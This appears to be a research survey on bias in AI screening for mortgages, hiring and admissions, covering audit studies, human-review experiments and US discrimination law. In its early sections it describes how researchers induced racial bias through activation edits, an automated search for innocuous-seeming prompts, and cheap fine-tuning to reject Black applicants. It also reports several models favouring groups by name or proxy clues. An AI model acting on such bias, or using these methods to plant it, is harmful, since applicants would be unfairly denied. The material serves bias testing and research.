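A model can treat groups equally and still represent race in a way that could affect its decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann examined this in Gemma-3 12B, which had approved almost equal shares of applications with White and Black names in their mortgage test (27.27% and 27.13%).

The researchers calculated the average difference μ between the activations for Black and White names at each layer. They then added a multiple of it to an application's activations *h*:

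*h*′ = *h* + αμ

They applied this to 32 approved applications with White names. In some middle layers, setting α to 40 turned nearly all the approvals into denials. Pushing rejected applications with Black names in the opposite direction produced few approvals. Differences between names from the same racial group had much less effect, which suggests the result was not just a reaction to unfamiliar words.

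This shows that the model can use information about race in a mortgage decision, but because the researchers multiplied the natural difference by up to 40, it doesn't show that the model normally does. The direction of the effect also depended on the model. In Qwen2.5 14B, approvals for applicants with Black names were the easiest to overturn. Llama 3.1 8B stopped giving coherent answers when the researchers changed the layers that mattered.

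Ordinary text could also bring out the bias. Tripathy and Buckmann had another model search for instructions that would lower approvals for Black names without openly asking for discrimination. The most damaging prompt told Gemma to favour applicants whose name and region suggested "social credibility". In a test on new applications, Gemma approved 37.6% of those with White names and 10.0% of those with Black names. Results varied widely, and the most damaging prompt from another search produced a gap of only 1.8 percentage points.

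Few lenders would write such a prompt, but some might ask for applicants who resemble their most reliable past customers. The study suggests that a lender should repeat its bias test even after changing instructions that seem unrelated to race.

Additional training could also produce bias. The researchers deliberately trained the model to reject Black applicants, using 500 pairs of applications and adjusting only 5,888 parameters added to a model with 12 billion. This created a consistent racial gap, and the computing time cost less than a dollar. A company that trains a model on its own past decisions might introduce bias without intending to, so it has reason to test the model again afterwards.

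These findings support changing a model's activations as well as its instructions. However, when Tripathy and Buckmann used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features, they found none that clearly stood for race. Information about race may be spread across many features, in which case an edit along a single direction could leave some of it in place.

### Why instructions may fail

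Nobody has established why anti-bias prompts fail, but the written reasons in the experiment by Karvonen and Marks suggest one explanation. A model told to ignore race can leave race out of its argument, but the candidate's name may already have affected whether it treats a military career as a strength or a weakness. The argument would then contain nothing about race for the model to correct. This is a conjecture, and a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

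The cause may also lie in training. Tamkin and colleagues speculate that the people who rated Claude's answers had different preferences from the general public, or that the model generalized too far from examples meant to counter racism and sexism. Gao and colleagues also suspect post-training. If post-training is the cause, a warning about discrimination could strengthen the preference by triggering what the model learned from those examples. Testing this would require running the same realistic prompts without any anti-bias text, a comparison that Karvonen and Marks do not report.

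A long company description might also distract a model from a short instruction, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini's gap returned when the researchers added only a few sentences about strict selection.

The newest models need fresh tests. Karvonen and Marks used commercial models from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since Hoffstedde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6. Vohra and Ravikiran tested newer models and found no significant gap in hiring, but the older models also looked fair until their prompts became realistic. A better test would use an employer's actual instructions, company description and cutoff, and run every application with and without the anti-bias prompt.

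## Do hidden names and human reviewers make the outcome fairer?

An employer that doesn't trust a model to ignore an applicant's name can delete the name before the model reads the file. *Anonymisation* usually also removes photos, dates of birth, gender and nationality. Hoffstedde and colleagues' test showed that it works well against bias that comes from the name itself.

Even without a name, an application still contains clues to traits such as race and gender. Models given no names favoured applicants with links to historically Black colleges. Amazon's abandoned tool marked down résumés that mentioned a "women's chess club", according to *Invisible Filters* (2025). Languages, hobbies and volunteering can also act as proxies for such traits.

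### The Singapore test

*Small Changes, Big Impact* measured how much such clues matter. The researchers collected 100 real job advertisements in Singapore, five for each of 20 occupations, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a nameless résumé for each. They then made 40 more versions of every résumé, keeping the work history and education the same but adding a short section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The section suggested a man or woman who was Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian, with five variations for each of the eight groups. One Chinese man spoke Mandarin, led a robotics club, repaired electronics as a volunteer and built his own computers. One Indian woman spoke Tamil, performed and taught Indian dance, and sewed traditional outfits.

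Models identified ethnicity with an F1 score of at least 0.92 and gender with a score of at least 0.91. F1 penalises both missed and false identifications, and a perfect score is 1. Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity from the listed languages alone, but it relied on activities, volunteering and hobbies to identify gender.

Eighteen models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then judged the résumés in two formats. In direct comparisons, the model compared a version with the extra section to the original, in both orders, and could declare a tie. A win counted as 1 and a tie as a half, so a model with no preference would average 50%. In the other format, the model scored each résumé separately from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group reached the highest score for a job. The table shows the results of the direct comparisons.

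| Type of occupation | Chinese | Caucasian | Malay | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly male | 59.2% | 58.1% | 56.2% | 55.6% |
| Mostly female | 63.8% | 61.2% | 60.3% | 60.3% |
| Balanced | 64.8% | 60.8% | 59.3% | 58.0% |

All four ethnic groups beat the plain résumé, probably because the models rewarded extra detail, but Chinese applicants always did best. Across the eight combinations of ethnicity and gender, the gap between the best and worst group averaged 6.5 percentage points in direct comparisons and 6.3 points in scoring. The gap ranged from about 3 points for Llama 4 Maverick to 12 for Gemma 3 12B. Chinese men ranked highest on average in both formats. In scoring, men ranked above women in every ethnic group, and Malay women came last.

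The models' scores were also sensitive to irrelevant details in general. If the extra section had made no difference, every group would have reached the top score for every job, but on average this happened for only about 30% of jobs. An applicant of any ethnicity could therefore lose a place on a shortlist because of a hobby.

Asking the models for a two- or three-sentence explanation before the answer did not reduce the average gap, which rose to 7.2 points in both formats. But about as many models improved as got worse, so the results don't show that explanations increase bias.

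### Recognising a group and treating it differently

Languages revealed ethnicity so clearly that an employer might delete them from résumés. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested whether that would be enough to hide an applicant's background. All 620 of its invented Australian résumés listed only English, but the text about community work and interests varied. Nine open models identified the applicant's background in 76% of cases. They were always right when the clues were explicit, but with the faintest clues their success rate ranged from 9% to 69%.

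The models made little use of this information when scoring applicants. Any common difference between minority and Anglo-Australian applicants was less than 0.13 points out of 100. When the models had to choose between two résumés, one comparison produced an impact ratio of 0.39, which looks like severe discrimination. The disparity disappeared once the models could declare a tie, which seven of the nine did at least 94% of the time.

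That problem can't explain the Singapore results, because those models could already declare ties. The Singapore researchers also tested four models on résumés that differed only in the language line. The version with Mandarin did best in all four, and the gap between the best and worst languages ranged from 0.8 to 13.3 points. None of the advertisements required a language, but a recruiter in a mostly Chinese city might value Mandarin, so part of this gap may reflect a judgement that Mandarin is useful. Anonymised résumés clearly reveal background, but the harm this causes seems to depend heavily on the model and the clue.

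Applicants who use a chatbot to write their résumés may add clues to their identity without knowing it. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, had five models write German résumés from the same profiles under different names. They then deleted the names and neutralised gendered job titles, for example by changing the feminine *Beraterin* (consultant) to *Berater*. A simple statistical program could still reliably identify the résumés written for women, because the models had used slightly different neutral words in them. Whether a name had been Turkish or German was much harder to detect. The experiment did not test whether these differences would affect a screening model's decisions.

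### When deletion removes merit

An employer could delete the section on interests, but it may contain evidence of ability. Membership in a robotics club can show technical skill, and the treasurer of an Asian student association has managed money. The Singapore researchers argue that such skills can't fully explain their results, because Chinese applicants came first in every type of occupation. But 15 of the 18 models ranked Chinese men highest for gender-balanced occupations and only 4 did for mostly female ones, which suggests that the models partly matched activities to jobs.

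Deleting résumé entries that reveal an applicant's group hurts people with short careers most, because they have little else to show. An employer could instead remove only the group's name, leaving "treasurer of a student society", though none of these studies tested this. Holistic admissions review is meant to consider an applicant's background, so hiding it can defeat the purpose.

Anonymisation also makes bias harder to measure. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, stopped asking job seekers for their gender in 2021 and hid names and photos from its recruiters. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) therefore had to infer many people's gender from first names in the database to compare outcomes for men and women. An employer can avoid this by storing such data separately, where neither the model nor the recruiter can see it.

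### How closely people follow a biased AI

The other common safeguard is a human reviewer. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, cite a 2024 poll in which only 21% of companies said they rejected applicants without human review. To find out whether reviewers correct a biased AI, they ran an experiment with 528 people recruited online in the US.

Participants read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian men, all equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, so anyone who avoided him had to favour one group. Each participant made one choice without AI recommendations and three with them. The researchers wrote the recommendations to simulate different degrees of bias, and based the moderate bias on the behaviour of real embedding models.

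The table shows the estimated chance that a participant chose more White than non-White candidates. The percentages in brackets are the shares of recommendations that favoured White candidates.

| AI recommendations | High-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% (50%) | 54% (50%) |
| Moderately favour White men | 75% (74%) | 70% (77%) |
| Moderately favour other men | 25% (26%) | 23% (24%) |
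| Only White men | 90% (100%) | 85% (100%) |
| Only other men | 9% (0%) | 14% (0%) |

With moderate bias, participants' choices matched the AI's almost exactly. They resisted only when the AI recommended a single race, and then only slightly.

The experiment's design made it easy to defer to the AI. The four main candidates were equally good and the AI never recommended the unqualified one, so following it never meant choosing a weaker candidate. Most participants also had little or no hiring experience. The experiment shows that a recommendation can settle a close decision, where Castleman and colleagues found models least reliable, but it doesn't show that people would accept an obvious mistake.

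An implicit association test, which measures how quickly someone links a racial group with high or low status, may have weakened the effect. Participants who took the test before screening chose candidates who went against the stereotype up to 13% more often. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) presents this as a 13% drop in bias, but none of the direct comparisons between people who took the test before screening and those who took it after was statistically significant.

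Distrusting the AI protected people only partly from its bias. Those who considered its advice unimportant changed their choices by an average of only 4% when its severe bias matched the usual stereotypes, but by 49% when it contradicted them. They may have recognised only the kind of bias they expected.

A biased AI can also affect people's decisions after they stop using it. Kuhl and Bush (2025), in *When Bias Backfires*, had 294 people choose between pairs of candidates, first alone, then with an AI that favoured one gender, then alone again. When the candidates were similar, participants followed the AI 70% of the time. Only eight reported noticing the gender bias, though the question where they could have mentioned it was optional. Afterwards, their own choices leaned toward the AI's bias if it had given no reasons, but against it if the AI had explained what would have changed its recommendation.

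### When professionals overrule the AI

Professionals can be much less deferential. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 HR and banking workers in Italy and Germany. Each reviewer picked one person from each of 12 pairs of real people, who had earlier either done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. Reviewers earned more if they picked people who had done well on the sums or repaid more.

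Some reviewers saw recommendations from a model that used gender and nationality, and others saw recommendations from one that did not. Both were random forests, which combine many simple decision rules, rather than language models. Even when the AI rated one applicant much higher, reviewers chose that person only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by following its advice. They followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one.

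The reviewers deferred to the AI only to a limited extent, but it still changed who benefited. Without AI, they favoured women. With the discriminatory AI they favoured men, and with the fair AI the gender gap disappeared. The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality, partly because reviewers overruled it to suit their own preferences. The European Commission ran the study, and its EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

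People probably deferred to the AI at different rates in these experiments because they faced different choices. Wilson and colleagues' participants chose among equally qualified candidates and had little reason to disagree with the AI, whereas the applicants in the Commission's experiment differed in age, education, income and interview score. Reviewers may therefore defer to the AI in close cases and follow their own preferences in others.

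### Recruiters at Jobindex

The best evidence in favour of human involvement comes from real recruiting at Jobindex. Its recruiters search about 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a job. Since 2023, software has also shown them 100 recommended candidates, which they can use or skip. The software is a cross-encoder, a model that reads a job advertisement and a CV together and predicts how well they match. Unlike a chatbot, it takes no instructions.

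Kaya, who works for Jobindex, and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs over 27 months. For each group of candidates, they divided the selection rate for women by the rate for men.

| Candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| AI's top recommendations, without human review | 0.70 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Contacted by recruiters who used the AI's list | 0.85 |
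| Of these, chosen from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| Of these, found in the recruiter's own later search | 0.88 |

Recruiters chose a more balanced group than the AI did, and those who used its list before searching for themselves did best. The AI favoured men even though recruiters could no longer see names or photos. Kaya and Bogers suspect that it learned this from decisions recruiters made when they could still see them.

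The study is quasi-experimental, meaning it compares real cases without assigning them at random. Recruiters decided whether to use the list, often based on the industry and the difficulty of the job, so the two sets of jobs may have differed from the start. They appear to have, because the ratio for the AI's own recommendations was 0.71 for jobs where recruiters used the list and 0.70 overall, which implies about 0.68 for jobs where they skipped it. That difference of about 0.03 is most of the 0.04 advantage that recruiters using the list had over recruiters working alone. The comparison with the AI alone is more reliable, because recruiters improved on its ratio even when they chose from its list.

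The ratios also compare women and men across the whole database, not among people qualified for each job, so a ratio below 1 may partly reflect which jobs employers advertised.

### What a reviewer needs to correct a model

Human review can help in ways that selection rates don't measure. A person can ask an applicant about a gap in the file, notice that the model misread a date, and answer for the decision. Despite their results, Wilson and colleagues oppose removing people from hiring. But a reviewer who only approves a model's list has little chance of correcting it.

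The most basic requirement is that reviewers can see the rejected files. If a model rejects 900 of 1,000 applicants and the reviewer sees only the other 100, the reviewer cannot correct a wrongful rejection. Jobindex's recruiters could search the whole database, and their own searches produced the most balanced results. Reading all 900 rejected files at a minute each would take 15 hours, so an employer that wants to save time could have reviewers read a random sample instead.

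Reviewers also need enough time for each file. At Jobindex, women's share rose as recruiters moved from glancing at candidates to opening their CVs and then contacting them, possibly because the recruiters were paying more attention.

Reviewers might be less influenced by the model's recommendation if they recorded their own score before seeing the model's. Virginia Tech does something similar when it compares a human and an AI score for each essay. None of these experiments tested this order directly, and the Jobindex results don't support it, since recruiters who saw the AI's list first did slightly better. But those recruiters then searched for other candidates, while a reviewer with a single file and a recommended verdict has nothing to compare the verdict with.

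Formal authority to overrule the model may not be enough either. In interviews after the Commission's experiment, professionals said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. An employer can set out in writing when reviewers should override it, but also needs to check the overrides for bias, because reviewers may use them to favour people they prefer.

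Even a careful reviewer can't see a pattern in a single file, as Claude Sonnet 4's opposite verdicts on Tamika Williams and Todd Baker showed. Someone therefore has to compare results across groups, both before and after human review.

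## What does US discrimination law forbid?

A gap between groups is unlawful only if it results from disparate treatment or, under some laws, is a disparate impact that the decision-maker cannot justify. Disparate treatment by race is unlawful in hiring, lending and admissions. The disparate impact rule has always applied more narrowly, and the federal government has been abandoning it since April 2025, although Congress has not changed the underlying statutes.

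### The two doctrines in employment law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers from rejecting people "because of" their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Since 1991, it has been enough for the trait to be one motivating factor among several. An employer that proves it would have rejected the applicant anyway can avoid paying damages, but it has still broken the law.

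Disparate impact began with the Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The power company required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black applicants and employees more often, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because Title VII also covered practices that were "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

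The Court made such claims harder to win in *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), a case about an Alaskan salmon cannery. Workers had to identify the specific practice that caused the disparity, and they also had to persuade the court that it lacked a business justification. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress moved that second burden to the employer and wrote the doctrine into Title VII. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's legal advisers, describes the resulting three steps:

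1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller impact.

Suppose a language model marks applicants down for gaps in employment and so rejects more women. The women would first have to show that this screening lowered their selection rate. The employer would then need evidence that unbroken employment matters in that job. Even if the employer had that evidence, the women could win by showing that a short skills test would find good workers just as well and exclude fewer women.

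The first step is difficult with a language model because nobody can identify the rule it applied. The 1991 Act partly solves this problem by allowing a court to treat the whole decision process as one practice if the applicant shows that its parts can't be separated for analysis. A process in which a model makes a single decision on a résumé would seem to qualify.

Balanced final results do not excuse a discriminatory step earlier in the selection process. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court let employees challenge a test that had screened them out even though the employer's final promotions favoured their group. People rejected by a model in the first round can therefore still bring claims against the employer, even if a recruiter restores the balance in the last round.

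Separate laws cover age and disability. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims by older workers in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), and the age claims in *Mobley v. Workday*, a suit against a maker of hiring software, use that theory. But two federal appeals courts have held that only existing employees, not job applicants, can bring such claims. The disability statute forbids selection criteria that tend to screen out disabled people unless the criteria are job-related, so a disabled applicant may not need group statistics to prove a claim.

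### The four-fifths rule

In 1978, four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under these guidelines, the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths (80%) of the highest group's rate. If an employer advances 60% of men and 45% of women, the impact ratio is 45 / 60 = 0.75, which is below the 0.8 threshold. Rates of 50% for men and 47.9% for women give a ratio of 47.9 / 50 = 0.96, which is above it.

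The ratio takes no account of how many people applied. A standard test for chance does:

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two selection rates, *p* is the rate for both groups combined, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants. Chance alone produces a *z* above 2 or below −2 about 5% of the time. The table applies the test to groups of equal size.

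| Applicants in each group | Selection rates | Impact ratio | *z* | How often chance produces a gap this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% and 45% | 0.75 | 0.95 | 34% of the time |
| 1,000 | 60% and 45% | 0.75 | 6.7 | Almost never |
| 1,000 | 50% and 47.9% | 0.96 | 0.94 | 35% of the time |
| 10,000 | 50% and 47.9% | 0.96 | 3.0 | 0.3% of the time |

The small employer in the first row fails the four-fifths rule even though its gap could easily be due to chance, while the large employer in the last row passes even though its gap is almost certainly real. Under the guidelines, smaller differences can still count as adverse impact if they are statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not if the numbers are small. The rule is a guide for agencies, and an employer that passes it can still lose in court.

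The requirement of practical significance matters more with software, because a model that processes a million applications will produce statistically significant gaps of a fraction of a point. A judge would have to decide whether gaps that small harm anyone enough to matter.

### What each kind of test can prove

A paired test is mainly relevant to disparate treatment, because it isolates the effect of a cue to a protected characteristic, such as a name. The law sets no minimum size for such an effect. An average gap of two points passes the four-fifths rule, but if a name caused the gap, passing the rule is no defence against a claim by someone who was denied an interview because of their name.

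Disparate impact arises from differences between real applicants, and a paired test removes those differences, so an impact ratio calculated from one is weak evidence about disparate impact. To look for it, an employer has to compare selection rates between groups of actual applicants.

Selection rates can also support a claim of disparate treatment. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court accepted statistics, alongside individual workers' experiences, as evidence of a pattern of intentional discrimination. But statistics alone seldom rule out innocent explanations.

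The Office of Legal Counsel describes Title VII as concerned with motive, but also cites a Supreme Court decision under which "because of" refers to causation. When a human recruiter rejects Black applicants, motive and cause usually coincide. A language model, however, can reject an applicant because of race without anyone at the company intending or noticing it. It is unsettled whether the employer has then committed disparate treatment. An employer that ran a paired test, saw a racial gap and kept using the model would be much harder to defend. The question used to be less pressing because a disparate impact claim could succeed without proof of motive.

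### Preferences for women and minority applicants

Most of the significant gaps in Gao and colleagues' newer models favoured Black applicants or women. The law treats these preferences the same as preferences for white applicants or men. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), a heterosexual woman claimed that her employer had denied her a promotion and then demoted her in favour of gay colleagues. Lower courts had required extra evidence from her because she belonged to a majority group. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement, holding that Title VII protects every individual equally.

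An employer can't defend a model's preference for Black names by saying that it compensates for discrimination elsewhere. The Supreme Court allowed some voluntary affirmative action plans in *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, withdrew its guidelines on such plans in June 2026, but that did not reverse the two decisions, as J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) points out. The decisions would still be little help here, because an unexplained preference inside a commercial model is not a plan that an employer adopted to correct a specific imbalance.

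*Ames* concerned only disparate treatment. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that White people and men can bring disparate-impact claims on the same terms as everyone else and cites language in *Griggs* about "minority or majority" groups. Some legal scholars disagree, as did the US Commission on Civil Rights in 1981.

### Correcting a biased model

The law limits how an employer can correct a disparity. New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam on which White candidates did better. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that discarding them was itself disparate treatment, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would lose such a suit.

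Throwing out a model's shortlist because too few Black applicants are on it could be unlawful for the same reason. Adding points to one group's scores, or giving that group a lower cutoff, is even riskier because the 1991 Act explicitly bans both for employment tests. Employers have more freedom before anyone applies. In *Ricci*, the Court said that an employer may consider, while designing a test, how to give people of every race a fair opportunity. An employer could therefore try out several models on invented résumés, reword the prompt or remove an irrelevant criterion before screening begins.

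The activation editing that Karvonen and Marks tested seems easier to defend than a separate cutoff, because it moves every applicant to the same midpoint and gives nobody extra points. But someone has to use race to find the direction to edit, and the Office of Legal Counsel maintains that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, whether the edit is legal depends largely on whether the employer wanted to stop names from affecting decisions or to reach a particular racial mix.

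### How federal agencies stopped enforcing disparate impact

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. Under the order, agencies had to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The Justice Department and the EEOC also had to review pending cases and positions that relied on disparate-impact liability, according to the National Law Review.

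The EEOC acted first on its caseload, telling staff in a memo of 15 September 2025 to close every charge based solely on disparate impact by the end of that month. The workers who filed those charges were to get letters by 31 October giving them 90 days to sue on their own, according to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers' Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025). If a charge alleges both disparate impact and disparate treatment, investigators now pursue only the disparate treatment claim, according to the law firm Benesch.

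A delivery driver filed one of the closed charges, saying that Amazon's quotas left no time for bathroom breaks and that this was harder on women. She sued the EEOC for closing it. Duane Morris' *The EEOC Can Chart Its Own Path* reports that the agency won.

The closures matter especially for AI screening because a rejected applicant sees only one decision, whereas an EEOC investigator can demand the employer's selection rates. The agency has also cut many of its statisticians and labour economists, whom Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) calls critical for cases about unintentional discrimination by hiring software.

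The legal rationale came on 9 June 2026, in the opinion by the Office of Legal Counsel. It concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional, and that disparate impact should serve only as a way of detecting likely intentional discrimination. It keeps the three steps but makes each easier for employers:

- An applicant must prove, from the first pleading onwards, that the specific practice caused the disparity.
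- An employer need only show that the practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores count as job-related from the start.
- An applicant's proposed alternative must work equally well, taking cost into account. If that is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

The opinion doesn't discuss language models. If courts accepted its reasoning, an employer whose model screened out one group might only have to give a plausible link between the score and the job. Under the 1978 guidelines, the employer would have to show that the score predicts performance or reflects the work. Several of the models that Castleman and colleagues tested often failed to pick the better candidate, so the choice of standard could decide a case involving one of them.

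The federal government's personnel office, OPM, later removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring rules. In October 2026, the EEOC rescinded its 2012 guidance on criminal records in hiring. It also plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, the official source of the four-fifths rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review, but the EEOC had not announced a final decision by early December.

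In July 2026, the EEOC (2026) proposed to stop collecting large companies' yearly reports on the race and sex of their workers. On 8 December, it voted 2–1 to do so, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). Investigators had used the reports since the 1960s to choose which employers to examine. EEOC chair Andrea Lucas argues that companies misused the figures to favour some groups, and that the agency can still subpoena data when it needs them.

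None of this repeals disparate-impact liability in employment. The EEOC can't repeal it, because Title VII lets the agency issue binding rules only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting, as the EEOC acknowledges in its 2026 regulatory plan. The Justice Department's opinion guides the executive branch but not the courts. An employment lawyer interviewed by SHRM called it a significant shift in the federal position but not a change in the statute. Applicants can still sue under the 1991 Act, and many states have their own discrimination laws, including some about AI.

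### Lending after July 2026

The change in lending went further because an agency rewrote a binding rule. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in all kinds of credit, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B. From 1977, the regulation recognised disparate impact under the name "effects test". On 22 April 2026, the CFPB published a rule, in force since 21 July, which states that the Act contains no such test.

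Disparate treatment and the deliberate use of a proxy remain unlawful, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. A lender that chose neighbourhood as a criterion in order to exclude Black borrowers would still break the law. If a lender's language model used addresses in the same way without anyone intending it, the lender probably would not be liable, at least on the CFPB's reading.

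The same rule bars for-profit lenders from restricting eligibility by race or sex in lending programmes that help disadvantaged groups, which they could previously do. It also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants to what a lender says or shows them, so choosing where to advertise no longer counts as discouragement by itself.

Mortgage applicants are also protected by a second federal law, the Fair Housing Act, which applies to loans to buy or improve a home and to home equity loans. In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Act covers disparate impact. The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate impact regulation, but liability would survive because it comes from the statute as the Court read it. Unlike credit law, the Act does not cover age or marital status.

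Borrowers who want a credit card, a car loan or an ordinary personal loan depend mainly on state law for protection. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there. The law is now uncertain for cases like the one in Coots and colleagues' audit, where a personal loan platform charged women too much for their actual risk without using gender. Women in that position would need a state law that protects them, or a federal court that rejects the CFPB's view of the Act.

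Two groups of organisations have sued to have the rule struck down. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington, DC, on 27 May 2026. They did not ask for a temporary block, so the rule took effect, and both sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit in federal district court in Boston on 29 October.

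Much will depend on the wording of the credit law. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court said that a discrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions and not just people's state of mind. Title VII does so by barring practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status. The credit law simply forbids discriminating on a prohibited basis, so Consumer Finance Monitor says the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB. The NCLC, a consumer law centre whose lawyers represent the plaintiffs in the second suit, replies that congressional reports expressly adopted the approach of *Griggs*, and that regulators of both parties followed it for half a century. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute, so the CFPB's opinion will not settle the matter.

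### Race in university admissions

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, which includes nearly all universities. Public universities are also bound by the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. For decades, the Supreme Court allowed universities to count race as one factor among many, until it held in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) that race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina were unlawful. The Court objected that the admissions programmes had no logical end point, and that categories such as "Asian" and "Hispanic" were too broad or arbitrary.

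A university may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected their life, provided it credits the person's courage or leadership and not their race. This distinction is hard even for human readers to make. A university that uses a language model could test whether the model makes it by changing the racial group named in an essay and keeping the rest the same. If the score changes, the model is probably responding to race itself.

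Low income and being the first in one's family to attend college are not protected characteristics under Title VI, so the preferences that Nghiem and colleagues found for such applicants would usually be lawful. However, there is a dispute about whether race-neutral criteria are lawful when they are meant to change the racial mix. Critics said that a Virginia school board had this aim when it replaced a selective high school's entrance exam with race-neutral criteria. A federal appeals court upheld the policy, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024. The Office of Legal Counsel relies on Justice Alito's dissent from that refusal.

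Disparate impact plays almost no part in admissions. *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) barred individuals from suing over it under Title VI, which left enforcement to federal agencies. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own Title VI regulations. An applicant whom a model marks down because of a ZIP code would now have to prove intentional discrimination.

A different law, Title IX, covers sex discrimination in education, but it exempts admissions to private undergraduate colleges. A model that favoured women would be a legal problem under Title IX for a public university or a master's programme, but not for a private college choosing its first-year students.

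### The case for and against disparate impact

The facts of *Griggs* are a good argument for the doctrine. Duke Power had rigidly segregated its jobs by race, and it introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect, yet the trial court found no intent to discriminate. Intent will be even harder to prove with a model whose makers and users never mention race. The National Women's Law Center (2026) adds that the threat of liability has led employers to set more careful and rigorous selection criteria. The doctrine can also help people outside any protected group, since a pointless requirement excludes some good White and male applicants too.

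The main argument against disparate-impact liability is that it pushes employers towards quotas. Nearly every selection method affects some group more than another, so an employer that wants to avoid lawsuits has a reason to select from each group at the same rate. The Office of Legal Counsel sees this as the government indirectly causing racial discrimination that the Constitution forbids it to practise directly. It also objects to the burden on employers. For one common type of study showing that a test predicts performance, the 1978 guidelines list 34 "essential" items of documentation, which few small employers could manage.

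The strength of the first objection depends on how often employers respond with quotas, and the opinion offers legal reasoning and individual cases but no data. Under Title VII, no employer has to give preferential treatment to correct an imbalance, and an employer with a useful test can defend it at the second step. The complaint about paperwork is more convincing, but it is a reason to simplify the guidelines, not to let "business necessity" mean no more than convenience.

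Limiting the law to intentional discrimination would also discourage employers from testing language models for gaps between groups. An employer that found a gap would have to act or risk appearing to have intended it. One that never tested would have no such knowledge to be used against it. Disparate-impact liability encourages testing, because employers can be liable for gaps they didn't know about.

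The Supreme Court has not decided whether disparate impact liability is compatible with equal protection. In *Ricci*, Justice Scalia predicted that "the war between disparate impact and equal protection" would come sooner or later, and The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, considers the issue ready for the Court now. The Court's 2026 voting rights ruling, *Louisiana v. Callais*, suggests that it might rule against disparate impact. It limited liability under part of the Voting Rights Act to circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination, even though Congress had amended that law to cover discriminatory results. But the Court accepted disparate impact with safeguards in *Inclusive Communities* and has not overruled that decision.

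## In the United States, who is liable and what must applicants be told?

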